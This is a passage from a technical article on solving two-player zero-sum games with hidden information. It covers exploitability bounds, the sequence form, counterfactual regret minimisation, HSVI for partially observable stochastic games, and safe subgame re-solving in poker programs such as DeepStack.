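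| Always b | R2 | −4.8 | 0.2 | −5 |

Player 2 picks the better deviation against each reply, so the exploitabilities are 1 and 3. Using p = 3/4 as the safe strategy would change the gains and losses, but not the differences between them.

An opponent can also lose more than he gains by exploiting the gap. In Matching Pennies on Christmas Morning, Bob gives up a penny with his gift and wins back only half a penny from Alice's fixed guess.

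Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, call the value an opponent gives up by choosing a worse action a *gift*. A player can safely use a weaker reply after such an action, as long as the opponent still does no better by choosing it. But the opponent gives up this value only once and may gain at every history the action leads to, so Brown and Sandholm add up the possible gains. In the worked game with green and blue lights, for example, a weaker reply can be harmless if the player uses it after one colour but unsafe if the player uses it after both.

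### An upper bound on the loss

Suppose some way of filling the blanks would make the joined strategy safe. Call the result π1ˢ, and let π1 be the same strategy with the blanks filled arbitrarily. Against any π2, play unfolds identically under both strategies until it reaches a history that the joined strategy doesn't cover. From then on, the two payoffs can differ by at most the range of the remaining rewards.

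Let u be the highest probability with which any strategy of player 2 can bring play to an uncovered history, and let t be the earliest stage at which this can happen. Since π1ˢ earns at least v, the exploitability of π1 is at most

u · (highest reward − lowest reward) · (γᵗ + γᵗ⁺¹ + … + γᴴ⁻¹).

The sum of powers of γ discounts the remaining stages and equals H − t when there is no discounting. The quantity u is the probability of reaching an uncovered history under the deviation that makes this most likely. Under the predicted play, that probability is zero.

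For example, in a game with ten stages, rewards between −1 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is about 0.31 if player 2 can reach an uncovered history with a probability of at most 0.05, and no earlier than stage 4. If the only uncovered histories are at the last stage, the bound falls to about 0.04.

In the worked game, player 2 can reach "right" for certain and the rewards range from −3 to 5, so the bound is 8. The actual loss against the worst reply is only 3. The bound is loose because it doesn't account for what player 2 gives up by deviating, and because no single choice by player 2 can lead to both 5 and −3.

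*Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) gives a more precise calculation. The method cuts off parts of the game tree and keeps only a lower and an upper bound on the payoffs beyond each cut. An *ε-certificate* consists of the remaining tree and a pair of strategies that form an ε-equilibrium even when each deviating player receives the most favourable payoff within the bounds. The strategies then remain an ε-equilibrium of the whole game whatever they prescribe at the omitted information sets. Checking a certificate takes time proportional to its size, not the size of the whole game.

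If we cut the worked game after R1 and R2, the payoffs lie between −3 and 1 after R1 and between −1 and 5 after R2. Player 1 can then guarantee −3, while player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 by playing L. The difference is 3, so every reply to "right" has an exploitability of at most 3, and always picking b has an exploitability of exactly 3.

### When no safe completion exists

The payoff-range bound fails if the instructions already in place are unsafe. In two-stage Matching Pennies, player 2 has no uncovered history, so u and the bound are both zero. But player 2's joined strategy may always pick heads, which has exploitability 1. The derivation assumed that some completion earns the game value against every opponent, but the only completion here does not earn it.

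We can correct the bound by adding the exploitability of the best available completion. Suppose the guard in the patrol game always goes north when all is quiet. Even with a perfect reply to the alarm, the guard loses 1 to an intruder at the south gate. After an alarm, the guard's choice of whether to go to the fence can change the payoff by 4, so the corrected bound is 1 + 4 = 5. If the guard never goes to the fence, the actual exploitability is 3, because the intruder can use only one of the two faults in any one play of the game. Brown and Sandholm make the same allowance when they change a strategy in only parts of a game. Even the least exploitable result may not be an equilibrium strategy, because the rest of the strategy stays fixed.

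The certificate calculation doesn't need this correction because it compares player 1's guarantee directly with what player 2 can enforce, whether or not a safe completion exists.

### Why the game value sets no limit

Multiplying every payoff after "right" in the worked game by a positive number K changes player 1's expected payoffs to K(4p − 3) after R1 and K(5 − 6p) after R2. The safe range of p is still 3/4 to 5/6, player 2 still prefers L, and the value is still 0. But the exploitability is now K for always picking a and 3K for always picking b.

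With K = 1,000, a player whose joined strategy happens to contain b can lose 3,000 in a game worth 0. The predicted occupancy state, the computed value and the joined strategy are the same as with K = 1, so the player cannot tell from the numbers along the predicted path how large the payoffs are elsewhere.

In experiments too, strategies could lose much more than the computed value. In one pursuit game, Escudie and colleagues' 2025 solver returned a value of 0 and a strategy with an exploitability of 95, although they don't attribute this loss to unreached histories. In a poker experiment, Brown and Sandholm used a simplified game to estimate one player's winnings at 35 thousandths of a big blind per hand, close to the true 37, but the other player's strategy could lose 112.

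### Small probabilities and approximate solvers

Zhang and Sandholm note that iterative methods typically return strategies that give every action some probability. Every history the game allows then has a nonzero probability and contributes to the calculation, though it may contribute very little.

Suppose that the predicted play reaches a history with probability δ, and player 1's reply there earns x less than the best reply to that play. The overall payoff against the predicted opponent falls by δx. A solver that accepts any result within ε of the best payoff will therefore accept any local loss up to

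x = ε/δ.

With ε = 0.01, the permitted loss is 0.1 at a history with probability 0.1, 1 at one with probability 0.01, and 10 at one with probability 0.001. Once the probability is small enough, only the game's payoffs limit the loss.

In the worked game, suppose the solver predicts that player 2 picks R1 with probability 0.0025 and L otherwise. After "right", player 1 earns 1 with a and −3 with b, so choosing b loses 4. This lowers the overall payoff by 4 × 0.0025 = 0.01, which is just within the tolerance. If player 2 then picks R1 every time, player 1 bears the full loss of 4, earning −3 instead of 1. The exploitability is 3 rather than 4 because player 2 would have lost 1 by playing R1 against a.

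An opponent can gain the full local loss only if the history is rare because of the opponent's own choices. Suppose instead that R1 led to "right" only once in 400 attempts, and otherwise to the same outcome as L. Player 2 could not make "right" more frequent, so always picking R1 would gain an average of 4/400 = 0.01.

A solver can avoid this problem by applying the tolerance ε to security levels, which already account for every deviation. Delage and colleagues' solver stops when an upper and a lower bound on the game's value differ by at most ε. Each bound comes with a strategy that guarantees it against a best-responding opponent, so the two strategies' security levels also differ by at most ε.

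Escudie and colleagues' 2025 guarantee also covers deviations. It depends on how far a reachable distribution can be from the nearest one the solver sampled, whatever player 2 has done. Over a long horizon, this distance must be very small for the guarantee to be useful. With ten stages, rewards between −1 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.9, even a distance of 0.01 guarantees only that exploitability is at most about 1.2.

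### Why the predicted opponent is a poor test

In the worked game, playing a strategy against the opponent the solver predicted can't test its reply to "right". That opponent plays L, so "right" never occurs and every p scores 0, however many matches are played.

Other fixed opponents can be misleading. The table adds one who picks L, R1 and R2 with equal probability.

| Probability of a after "right" | Average against L | Average against the random opponent | Exploitability |
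|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The most exploitable strategy scores highest against the random opponent. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, also object to ranking strategies by matches between them. One strategy can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, as in rock-paper-scissors.

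Match records have the same limitation. Suppose we swap the payoffs of a and b after "right", so that the safe range of p becomes 1/6 to 1/4. Matches in which player 2 always picked L produce identical records in the original and swapped games, but no p is safe in both games. The best compromise is p = 1/2, which has an exploitability of 1 in each.

*When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (2022) proves a general result of this kind for games in which both players see the state. Learning an equilibrium requires data not only on the equilibrium pair but also on what happens when either player deviates and the other does not.

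### Calculating a best response

A best-response calculation finds the fault by fixing player 1's strategy and letting player 2 optimise at every history. Let w(s, h1, h2) be the probability of state s and histories h1 and h2 if player 2 takes the actions in h2 with certainty. Player 2's predicted probabilities don't enter this quantity, so a deviation receives its full weight. Working backwards from the last stage, we calculate

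B(h2) = min over a2 of [ the sum over s, h1 and a1 of w(s, h1, h2) · d1(a1 given h1) · r(s, a1, a2) + γ · the sum over z2 of B(h2, a2, z2) ],

with B set to 0 after the last stage. At the start of the game, B is player 1's security level. If player 1 always picks b in the worked game, player 2 compares 0 from L, −3 from R1 and 5 from R2. The minimum is −3, so the exploitability is 3.

Since player 1's strategy is fixed, one backward pass is enough to find how much the opponent can gain. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) uses such a pass instead of an iterative game solver when the opponent's strategy is known throughout the game.

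The formula works only for a complete strategy, so any gaps have to be filled first, and the result describes the filled-in strategy. The evaluation in *NashDreamer* (2026), a learning method for games with hidden information, therefore first gets action probabilities from the trained network at every information set. It then computes each player's best response over the whole game tree.

Published exploitability figures can use different scales. Rudolph and colleagues define exploitability as half the sum of the two players' exploitabilities, so if player 1 always picks b and player 2 always picks L, they would report 1.5 rather than 3.

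Exact evaluation is practical for some fairly large games. Rudolph and colleagues released code that does it in less than two minutes on ordinary hardware for five games with millions of information states each, including versions of Liar's Dice and tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. But the work grows with the number of histories. In their 2025 experiments, Escudie and colleagues computed values for several games at a horizon of ten but did not finish the exploitability calculation.

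*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to train an opponent to exploit a fixed strategy in games too large to search in full. The trained opponent learned to exploit an agent based on AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. This kind of test can prove that a strategy is exploitable but not that it is safe, because the opponent may miss a weakness.

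### When leaving the gap may be reasonable

A missing instruction does no harm against an opponent who never deviates. Against one who deviates by accident, an unsafe reply may even do better than the safe one. If player 2 picks R1 and R2 equally often by mistake, always picking b earns player 1 an average of 1 per mistake, compared with 0.2 for the safe reply. To exploit the gap, player 2 has to know or guess how player 1 will reply. This is easier for an opponent who can study the strategy or try deviations over many matches.

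The extra computation needed to cover every deviation depends on the game. Zhang and Sandholm measured how much of the game tree they needed to prove that a pair of strategies was an exact equilibrium. They needed 3% of about 3.6 million nodes for a small poker game with thirteen card ranks, limited to twelve consecutive raises, and 16% of about 8.5 million nodes for a bidding game with prizes in random order.

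Some games offer no such saving. Zhang and Sandholm consider repeated Matching Pennies in which player 2 learns player 1's choice after each round, but player 1 never learns player 2's. They prove that for small ε, any ε-certificate must grow almost as fast as the whole game tree.

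## How do solvers that carry whole strategies avoid the gap?

Two standard ways of solving zero-sum games with hidden information work on each player's whole strategy at once, so they have no stage solutions to join. The solver of Delage and colleagues works one stage at a time, but it stores a strategy for the rest of the game with every bound it computes.

### The sequence form

Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel developed the *sequence form* in the 1990s. It turns the whole game into one linear program whose size grows with the number of histories rather than the much larger number of deterministic plans.

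Decision rules don't fit into a linear program directly, because probabilities from different stages multiply. The sequence form replaces them with *realisation weights*. The weight of taking action a1 at history h1 is

x(h1, a1) = ρ1(h1) · d1(a1 given h1),

where ρ1(h1), as before, is the product of player 1's probabilities for the past actions in h1. The weights at h1 must add up to ρ1(h1), which is the weight of player 1's previous action. Suppose the players play the worked game with L, R1 and R2 twice, and player 1's weight for "right, then a" is 0.8. The weights of a and b must then add up to 0.8 after "left" in the second round, and also after "right".

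Each course of play involves one weight from each player, so the expected payoff is linear in either player's weights when the other's are fixed. The best-response calculation described earlier can then become part of an optimisation over player 1's strategy. Let c(s, h1, h2) be the probability of state s and histories h1 and h2 if both players take the actions in those histories with certainty. The program is

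maximise B(start), subject to

B(h2) ≤ [ the sum over s, h1 and a1 of c(s, h1, h2) · x(h1, a1) · r(s, a1, a2) ] + γ · the sum over z2 of B(h2, a2, z2), for every h2 and a2,

together with the conditions on the weights. As before, B is 0 after the last stage.

Player 2's probabilities don't appear anywhere in this program. It has one inequality for every action at every history of player 2, including the actions that player 2 never takes in equilibrium. In the worked game, the inequalities reduce to

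B ≤ 0, B ≤ 4p − 3 and B ≤ 5 − 6p.

The maximum is B = 0, which requires p to be between 3/4 and 5/6. A solver that returns a corner of this set of solutions will choose 3/4 or 5/6, and both are safe. By contrast, the corners of the stage program at the predicted occupancy state were p = 0 and p = 1.

The solution can leave an instruction unspecified only where ρ1(h1) = 0, so the strategy is still complete. However, the program has to cover the histories of all stages together.

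### Counterfactual regret minimisation

*Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and co-authors introduced in 2007, replaces the large linear program with many simple updates. In each round, it goes through the whole game tree and, for each action at each history, adds to a running total of *regret*, the amount by which the action would have done better than the player's current rule. In the next round, the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals.

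The word "counterfactual" refers to how CFR weights these regrets. At h1, CFR uses the counterfactual reach probability κ(h1, π2), so the weight isn't reduced when player 1 rarely chooses to go there.

If both players start with equal probabilities and update at the same time, the worked game begins as follows.

| Round | Player 1's probability of a after "right" | Player 2's probabilities of L, R1 and R2 |
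|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2, 0.8, 0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0, 1, 0 |

Against equal probabilities, b earns more than a, so player 1 switches to b. Player 2 meanwhile moves towards R1, where b loses 3, and player 1 then regrets not having chosen a.

If player 2 chooses only L for a while, κ("right", π2) is zero and player 1's rule there stops changing. But if that rule is unsafe, player 2's regret for not choosing R1 or R2 grows each round until player 2 chooses one of them again.

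The guarantee applies to each player's average strategy over all the rounds, which CFR obtains by averaging realisation weights. Suppose player 1's average payoff was u, and neither player could have gained more than ε per round by using any one strategy throughout. Then player 1's average strategy earns at least u − ε against every strategy of player 2, and player 2's average strategy concedes at most u + ε to every strategy of player 1. The two exploitabilities therefore add to at most 2ε. Since regret is measured against every fixed strategy, the bound covers deviations that neither player tried.

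Oskari Tammelin's variant, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero. In the worked game, the total for b under ordinary CFR is −11.25 after five rounds, so b has to do well for some time before player 1 uses it again. With CFR+, player 1 can use an action again as soon as it does better than the current rule.

### Storing a strategy with each bound

Trey Smith and Reid Simmons designed *heuristic search value iteration* (HSVI) for problems with one decision-maker and a hidden state. It keeps upper and lower bounds on the value function and brings them closer together where this matters most. Delage and colleagues adapted HSVI to zs-POSGs.

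Each pass of their solver starts at σ₀ and moves forwards. At every stage, each player chooses the decision rule that looks best under the bound more favourable to that player, and the two rules determine the next occupancy state. After the last stage, the solver works backwards and adds new entries to both bounds.

An entry in the lower bound describes something player 1 could do. It contains

- a decision rule for the current stage,
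- a strategy for all later stages, and
- a vector with one number for each history that player 2 could have at the next stage.

Each number in the vector corresponds to one of player 2's histories. It is a lower bound on what player 1 will earn from then on by following the stored strategy, if player 2 has that history and responds as well as possible. The entry also records the conditional probabilities of player 1's histories given player 2's, because the vector depends on them. To use an entry at an occupancy state with different conditionals, the solver subtracts a penalty based on the maximum rate at which the value can change. The upper bound has the same structure with the players' roles reversed.

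In the worked game, player 2's histories at t = 1 are L, R1 and R2. Player 1 is idle at t = 0, so the entries for that stage differ only in what player 1 does after "right". The strategy of always picking a has the vector (0, 1, −1), and the strategy of always picking b has the vector (0, −3, 5).

### The linear program and its dual

Suppose the solver has stored both entries. Player 2 chooses probabilities for L, R1 and R2 to minimise the larger of w1 − w2 and −3w1 + 5w2. The solution is to play L, as in the Bellman equation.

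The dual of this program finds a mixture of player 1's stored entries. Let ψ(k) be the probability of using entry k. Let M(h2, a2, k) be the bound on player 1's payoff from entry k when player 2 takes a2 at h2, multiplied by the probability of h2. Then the dual is

maximise the sum over h2 of u(h2), subject to

u(h2) ≤ the sum over k of ψ(k) · M(h2, a2, k), for every h2 and a2,

with the probabilities ψ(k) adding up to 1. Delage and colleagues print the dual with one variable shared by all histories. That is correct at t = 0, where player 2 has only the empty history, but later stages need a separate u(h2) for each history. Their formula for the vectors does treat the histories separately.

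At t = 0 in the worked game, the constraints are

u ≤ 0, u ≤ ψ(a) − 3ψ(b) and u ≤ −ψ(a) + 5ψ(b).

The constraints are again those of the sequence form, with ψ(a) in place of p. The best worst case is 0, and every mixture that attains it is safe.

HSVI keeps this mixture, which joining stage solutions would lose. Delage and colleagues attribute the solver's global consistency to this backward step, which combines strategies for later stages while the opponent can still choose any of its current options.

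The same step also corrects unsafe rules at histories that do occur. In two-stage Matching Pennies, player 2's stored rules "always heads" and "always tails" have the vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) over player 1's two histories. Either rule alone solves the last stage, but only an equal mixture limits player 1's payoff to 0 at both histories.

### From the mixture to decision rules

The solver stores each mixture as the continuation of an entry one stage earlier, so the final strategy is a tree. To play it, a player draws an entry from the first mixture, follows that entry's decision rule, then draws the next entry from the mixture stored with it, and so on.

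The player has to remember which entries they drew. Averaging the decision rules stage by stage would lose this memory, and the player would do no better than the guard who forgot the first check.

Delage and colleagues get ordinary decision rules by averaging the realisation weights instead, much as in Kuhn's conversion. If the guard mixes equally between checking the north gate twice and checking the south gate twice, the weights of "north" and "north, then north" are both 0.5. Dividing the second weight by the first gives a probability of 1, so a guard who checked the north gate first will check it again.

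### What the solver does about unreached histories

After solving the dual at a later stage, the solver computes a new vector:

ν(h2) = u(h2) / (probability of h2).

Delage and colleagues claim in an appendix that a bound exists for every history, but the formula covers only histories with positive probability. Their code skips the other histories and stores no decision rules for them.

An individual entry can therefore have the same gap as a joined strategy. When the planner predicts L, player 1's new rule has no instruction for "right", and the formula gives no numbers for R1 and R2. The missing instruction does no harm if the numbers used for R1 and R2 are lower bounds that hold whatever player 1 does. The lowest total reward still possible, −3 in the worked game, is one such bound, and the solver already uses it for its initial entries.

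The table shows what the solver would do next. At first all of player 2's choices look equally good, so suppose the solver picks L.

| Pass | Player 2's probabilities of L, R1 and R2 | Player 1's reply to "right" | New vector | Lower bound on the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | None | (0, −3, −3) | −3 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | a | (−3, 1, −3) | −3 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | b | (−3, −3, 5) | −1.59 |
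| 4 | 0.47, 0.35, 0.18 | a | (0, 1, −1) | −0.33 |
| 5 | 0.67, 0, 0.33 | b | (0, −3, 5) | 0 |

The upper bound is 0 from the first pass onwards, because player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 by choosing L. The solver continues because the bounds are 3 apart. Wherever player 1 lacks a good reply, the lower bound is low, so player 2 goes there next. By the fifth pass, the solver has the two vectors it needs for a safe mixture.

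If the missing numbers were filled with zeros, the first vector would be (0, 0, 0), both bounds would equal 0, and the solver would stop with no instruction for "right". This mistake would be easy to make because the coefficients M(h2, a2, k) are zero at histories with probability zero.

Delage and colleagues don't explain how their code fills in these numbers, but their procedure for extracting decision rules allows for missing rules. To find the weight of a sequence of actions, it looks for a next observation after which the rule is defined and adds up the weights there. It gives no instruction for the other observations. In the experiments where they could calculate best responses, the security levels of the returned strategies still lay between the computed bounds, as they should if the bounds are valid.

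### When the search stops

A pass doesn't always continue to the last stage. It ends early at stage t if the upper and lower bounds at the current occupancy state differ by no more than a threshold. Without discounting, the threshold is

ε − 2ρ · (λ₀ + λ₁ + … + λₜ₋₁),

where λⱼ limits how steeply the value can change at stage j and ρ is a small distance that the user chooses.

This rule ensures that the solver finishes. Once it has explored onwards from an occupancy state at stage t and updated the bounds there, the gap at that state is at most the threshold for stage t + 1. At any occupancy state within a distance ρ of it, the gap can be larger by at most 2ρλₜ, so it cannot exceed the threshold for stage t, and the solver does not need to explore onwards from there. A finite number of regions of radius ρ cover all the occupancy states at a stage, so the passes eventually end.

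The number of regions can be enormous. In the experiments, ε was 1% of the horizon times the range of rewards, and ρ was half its largest permitted value, which gives ρ = 0.001 for a horizon of 4. Regions of this size must cover a space whose number of dimensions grows exponentially with the horizon.

At t = 0, the threshold is ε. Each player's only history is the empty one, which has probability 1, so each vector is a single number and the formula never divides by zero. The solver returns the strategies stored with the best number in each bound. Since each strategy guarantees its bound and the bounds differ by at most ε, the two strategies form an ε-equilibrium.

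### Why shared equilibria are not enough

The description of the planner's game changed as the solver developed. In 2021, Delage and colleagues let both players observe the occupancy state and solved the planner's game by joining the solutions of its stages. They expected computing the value to also produce a strategy for the original game.

The 2022 version no longer assumes that players know each other's past rules. It contains the warning against concatenation and the claim that the two games share their equilibria. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Buffet and colleagues, 2023) repeats both.

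The two statements are compatible, because knowing that the games share their equilibria doesn't show how to assemble an equilibrium from separate stage calculations, so the solver still needs its stored strategies and vectors. Escudie and colleagues later described earlier algorithms for these games as ad hoc.

### Results from 2022

Delage and colleagues tested the solver on five small games. Two of them, Competitive Tiger and Adversarial Tiger, had been introduced by Auke Wiggers. Another two, Recycling Robot and a broadcast-channel problem, were team problems turned into zero-sum games by having player 2 minimise the reward. The fifth was a version of Matching Pennies in which player 1 earned 2 instead of 1 when both players chose heads. In the two-stage game, this makes each player's equilibrium probability of heads 0.4, so a solver can't find the equilibrium just by trying equal probabilities.

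The researchers compared HSVI with the sequence form, CFR+ and two search methods by Wiggers. Each had an hour on a machine with a laptop processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. The table gives the time three of the solvers took to reach the 1% target. If a solver didn't reach it within the hour, the table gives the remaining gap between the two players' security levels as a percentage of the horizon times the range of rewards.

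| Game | Horizon | HSVI | Sequence form | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive Tiger | 2 | 6 s | 1 s | 18 s |
| Competitive Tiger | 3 | 3.8% | 48 s | 30 min |
| Competitive Tiger | 4 | 4.8% | 14 min | No result |
| Competitive Tiger | 5 | 53.3%* | No result | No result |
| Recycling Robot | 3 | 4 min | 1 s | 13 min |
| Recycling Robot | 4 | 4.9% | 13 s | 1.5% |
| Recycling Robot | 5 | 10.7% | No result | No result |
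| Recycling Robot | 6 | 45.5%* | No result | No result |
| Adversarial Tiger | 4 | 2.6% | 8 s | 13 min |
| Broadcast channel | 3 | 27 s | 1 s | 1 min |
| Broadcast channel | 4 | 4.4% | 3 s | 47 min |
| Matching Pennies | 6 | 8 min | 2 s | 1 min |

*Gap between HSVI's own bounds, because the best-response calculation didn't finish.

HSVI did at least as well as Wiggers's methods throughout. Whenever the sequence form finished, it was at least as fast as HSVI, and usually much faster. CFR+ did better than HSVI on most of the longer games whose trees it could still traverse, but HSVI reached the target first in four cases, all with horizons of 2 or 3. These results are more mixed than Delage and colleagues' summary, which says that CFR+ outperformed HSVI unless CFR+ ran out of time.

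On the longest games, only HSVI returned anything within the hour. It merges histories that lead to the same predictions about the rest of the game, which helped especially in Recycling Robot. The returned strategies are often better than their bounds, so the starred gaps may overstate how exploitable they are, but a gap of 53.3% in Competitive Tiger still guarantees little about either player's strategy. That game has only two states, four actions and three observations per player, but by the fifth stage each player has 20,736 possible histories.

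## How does re-solving during play guard against deviations?

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, vastly more than Competitive Tiger, so no program can compute an instruction for each one in advance. Programs for such games usually prepare a rough strategy for the whole game, called a *blueprint*, and recompute parts of it during play for the situations that arise.

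Earlier poker programs relied on the blueprint alone and grouped similar hands and bets until about 10¹⁴ situations were left. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues report in *DeepStack* (2017) that four of these programs could lose more than three big blinds per hand, four times what a player loses by folding every hand. Recomputing also saves memory. Burch, Johanson and Bowling calculate in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013) that a complete strategy for two-player limit hold'em, in which bets have a fixed size, would fill over 200 terabytes, while their method of recomputing parts when needed would take 16 gigabytes.

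A program that re-solves during play could leave its strategy undefined at unreached histories until an opponent's move leads to one. It would then have to find a reply that is good against every way the opponent could have got there.

Re-solving recomputes a part of the game called a *subgame*, in a broader sense than Selten's. A subgame contains everything that can follow from certain situations, and players can always tell situations inside it from those outside. In poker, the public cards and bets define a subgame. In the worked game with L, R1 and R2, everything after "right" is a subgame, because both players know whether player 2 picked L. If all observations are private, the smallest subgame may be the entire rest of the game from a given stage onward.

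### Holding the opponent's past fixed

The simplest way to recompute a subgame is to assume that both players have followed the blueprint so far. This assumption gives a probability for each situation at the start of the subgame, and the program solves the game from there. Researchers now call this *unsafe subgame solving*. It has the same fault as joining stage solutions, because the new strategy only has to do well if earlier play followed the blueprint.

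Brown and Sandholm illustrate the danger with a game called Coin Toss. Player 1 sees whether a coin has landed heads or tails and can sell it for 0.5 if it is heads or −0.5 if it is tails. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses the side, and player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. Player 2 can hold player 1 to an average of 0 by guessing heads with probability 1/4. If the two sale prices were swapped, player 2 would have to guess heads with probability 3/4, even though the guessing subgame would be the same.

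In the blueprint, player 1 plays on with probability 3/4 after heads and 1/2 after tails. When player 2 has to guess, the coin is heads with probability 0.6, so unsafe solving has player 2 always guess heads. Player 1 can exploit this by selling after heads and playing on after tails, for an average payoff of 0.75. Player 2's blueprint strategy was crude and sometimes forfeited without guessing, but it limited player 1 to an average of at most 0.5.

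In the worked game, unsafe solving can't start after "right" if the blueprint gives R1 and R2 probability zero. If the blueprint gives R1 a tiny probability and R2 none, the program always picks *a*, a strategy with an exploitability of 1.

### Letting the opponent opt out

Burch and colleagues add one decision for the opponent. Suppose player 1 is recomputing. For each history h2 with which player 2 can enter the subgame, the program records what player 1 would earn with the old strategy if player 2 went there and then responded as well as possible. It then solves an *auxiliary game*, which later papers call a gadget game:

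1. Chance draws a situation at the entrance. The probabilities reflect chance and player 1's past choices, but leave out player 2's.
2. Player 2 sees h2 and chooses whether to enter the subgame or end the game for the recorded payoff.
3. If player 2 enters, play continues under the original rules.

The program no longer depends on assumptions about player 2's past choices. Player 2 can enter from any combination of histories, so player 1 needs a reply that works against all of them. Like the vectors in Delage and colleagues' solver, the recorded payoffs have one number for each of the opponent's histories.

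The recorded payoffs must be calculated as if player 2 responds well even at histories player 2 would normally avoid. An ordinary best response may prescribe any action at those histories, which could make the recorded payoff to player 1 too high.

### Why the new strategy is no more exploitable

The earlier best-response calculation used B(h2) for player 1's weighted payoff from h2 onwards against a best response. In this proof, B(h2) is that payoff under the old strategy, and B′(h2) is the payoff under the new one.

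In the auxiliary game, player 1 can reuse the old strategy and earn at least the sum of B(h2) over all entering histories. Player 2 can limit player 1 to exactly that sum by never entering. The sum is therefore the value of the auxiliary game, and an optimal strategy for player 1 must earn at least that much no matter which histories player 2 enters from. If B′(h2) were below B(h2) at some history, player 2 could enter from that history alone and bring the total below the value. So B′(h2) ≥ B(h2) at every entering history.

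The best-response calculation works backward from the subgame to the start of the full game. At each earlier history, it takes the minimum over player 2's actions of the immediate reward plus the later values. The rewards are the same because player 1's rules outside the subgame haven't changed, and none of the later values has fallen. So the value at the start, which is player 1's security level, can't have fallen either.

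If the solutions are only approximate, Burch and colleagues prove that exploitability rises by at most (n − 1)·ε₁ + ε₂. Here n is the number of entering histories, ε₁ bounds what player 2 could still gain at any of them under the old pair of strategies, and ε₂ is the error in solving the auxiliary game.

In this literature, a method is *safe* if the strategy it produces is never more exploitable than the one it replaces, though it may be just as exploitable.

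### Margins and gifts in the worked game

A joined strategy has no instruction after "right", so it provides no payoffs to record for R1 and R2. But player 2 could have got a payoff of 0 by picking L, so player 1's reply only has to keep player 2 from getting more than that. If 0 is recorded for both histories, a reply solves the auxiliary game when 4p − 3 and 5 − 6p are both at least 0. The solutions are therefore exactly the safe replies, from p = 3/4 to p = 5/6.

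*Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games* (Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way to choose among such solutions. The *subgame margin* is the smallest amount, over all entering histories, by which the new reply improves on the recorded payoff. *Max-margin* solving maximizes this margin. In the worked game it gives p = 0.8, with a margin of 0.2, as Miltersen and Sørensen's linear programs did.

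The outcome depends heavily on the recorded payoffs.

| Where the recorded payoffs come from | R1 | R2 | Replies that pass | Max-margin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What player 2 could get from L | 0 | 0 | p from 3/4 to 5/6 | 0.8 |
| An old strategy with p = 3/4 | 0 | 0.5 | p = 3/4 | 0.75 |
| An old strategy that always picks b | −3 | 5 | p = 0 | 0 |
| Always b, adjusted for gifts | −3 | −3 | Any p | 0.8 |

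The third row shows what can go wrong if a program fills the gap arbitrarily before re-solving. "Always b" earns 5 after R2, and both methods protect that payoff even though player 2 would never choose to give it. No other reply earns as much there, so both methods return "always b", which has an exploitability of 3.

*Reach-based solving*, which Brown and Sandholm introduced, avoids this by accounting for the opponent's gifts. Against "always b", player 2 would pick R1 and hold player 1 to −3. Choosing R2 instead would be a gift of 8. Player 1 can therefore accept as little as −3 after R2 without becoming more exploitable, so the program can improve its reply to R1. Max-margin then gives p = 0.8, as in the last row.

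Counting the full gift is harmless here because there is only one subgame to recompute. But a program may recompute whichever subgame arises. This changes the value of the opponent's alternatives and can make an apparent gift disappear. To guarantee an improvement even then, Brown and Sandholm use a lower bound on each gift that counts only alternatives that end the game at once. If L counts as such an alternative, the recorded payoff for R2 falls only from 5 to 0. Max-margin then gives p = 0.5, which reduces exploitability from 3 to 1.

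### Continual re-solving in DeepStack

The poker program DeepStack recomputes its strategy every time it has to act, uses the result for that one action and then discards it. It has no blueprint for the whole game. This procedure is called *continual re-solving*, and *Student of Games* (2021) describes it as an analogue of classical game search for games with hidden information.

Between decisions, DeepStack stores only two lists. Its *range* gives the probability of each hand it could hold, given how it has played. The other list gives a limit on what the opponent may earn with each possible hand. DeepStack updates both as follows:

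- After its own action, it updates its range by Bayes' rule and takes new limits from the strategy it has just computed.
- After a new public card, it removes impossible hands from its range and takes the limits it has already computed for that card.
- After the opponent's action, it changes nothing.

The last rule protects the program from deviations. The opponent could have chosen their best action, so the limit from before their choice still applies to whatever they chose. DeepStack doesn't need the action's probability, so an action with predicted probability zero causes no division by zero. The same reasoning justifies the first row of the table for the worked game. Before player 2 moves, the limit corresponds to a payoff of 0, and this carries over to both R1 and R2.

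Solving to the end of the game at every decision would take too long, so DeepStack looks only a few actions ahead and uses neural networks to estimate the value of each hand beyond that point. These values depend on both players' ranges, which change as the solver runs. Moravčík and colleagues therefore trained the networks on millions of situations with random ranges, so that the training would cover more than the ranges likely to arise in equilibrium.

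"DeepStack: Expert-Level Artificial Intelligence in Heads-Up No-Limit Poker" proves that if the value estimates have an error below ε and each re-solve runs for T rounds of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the strategy's exploitability is less than k₁ε + k₂/√T, where k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. In practice, DeepStack considered only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes, and going all-in. This let it act in under five seconds, but the guarantee no longer applied.

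In late 2016, 33 professionals played 44,852 hands against DeepStack, which won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. Moravčík and colleagues also tested it against local best response, a program that uses a limited search to look for weaknesses. Local best response had beaten the earlier poker programs by thousands of mbb per hand, but it lost at least 350 mbb per hand to DeepStack. Like testing against the trained opponents described earlier, this test can't prove that a strategy is safe.

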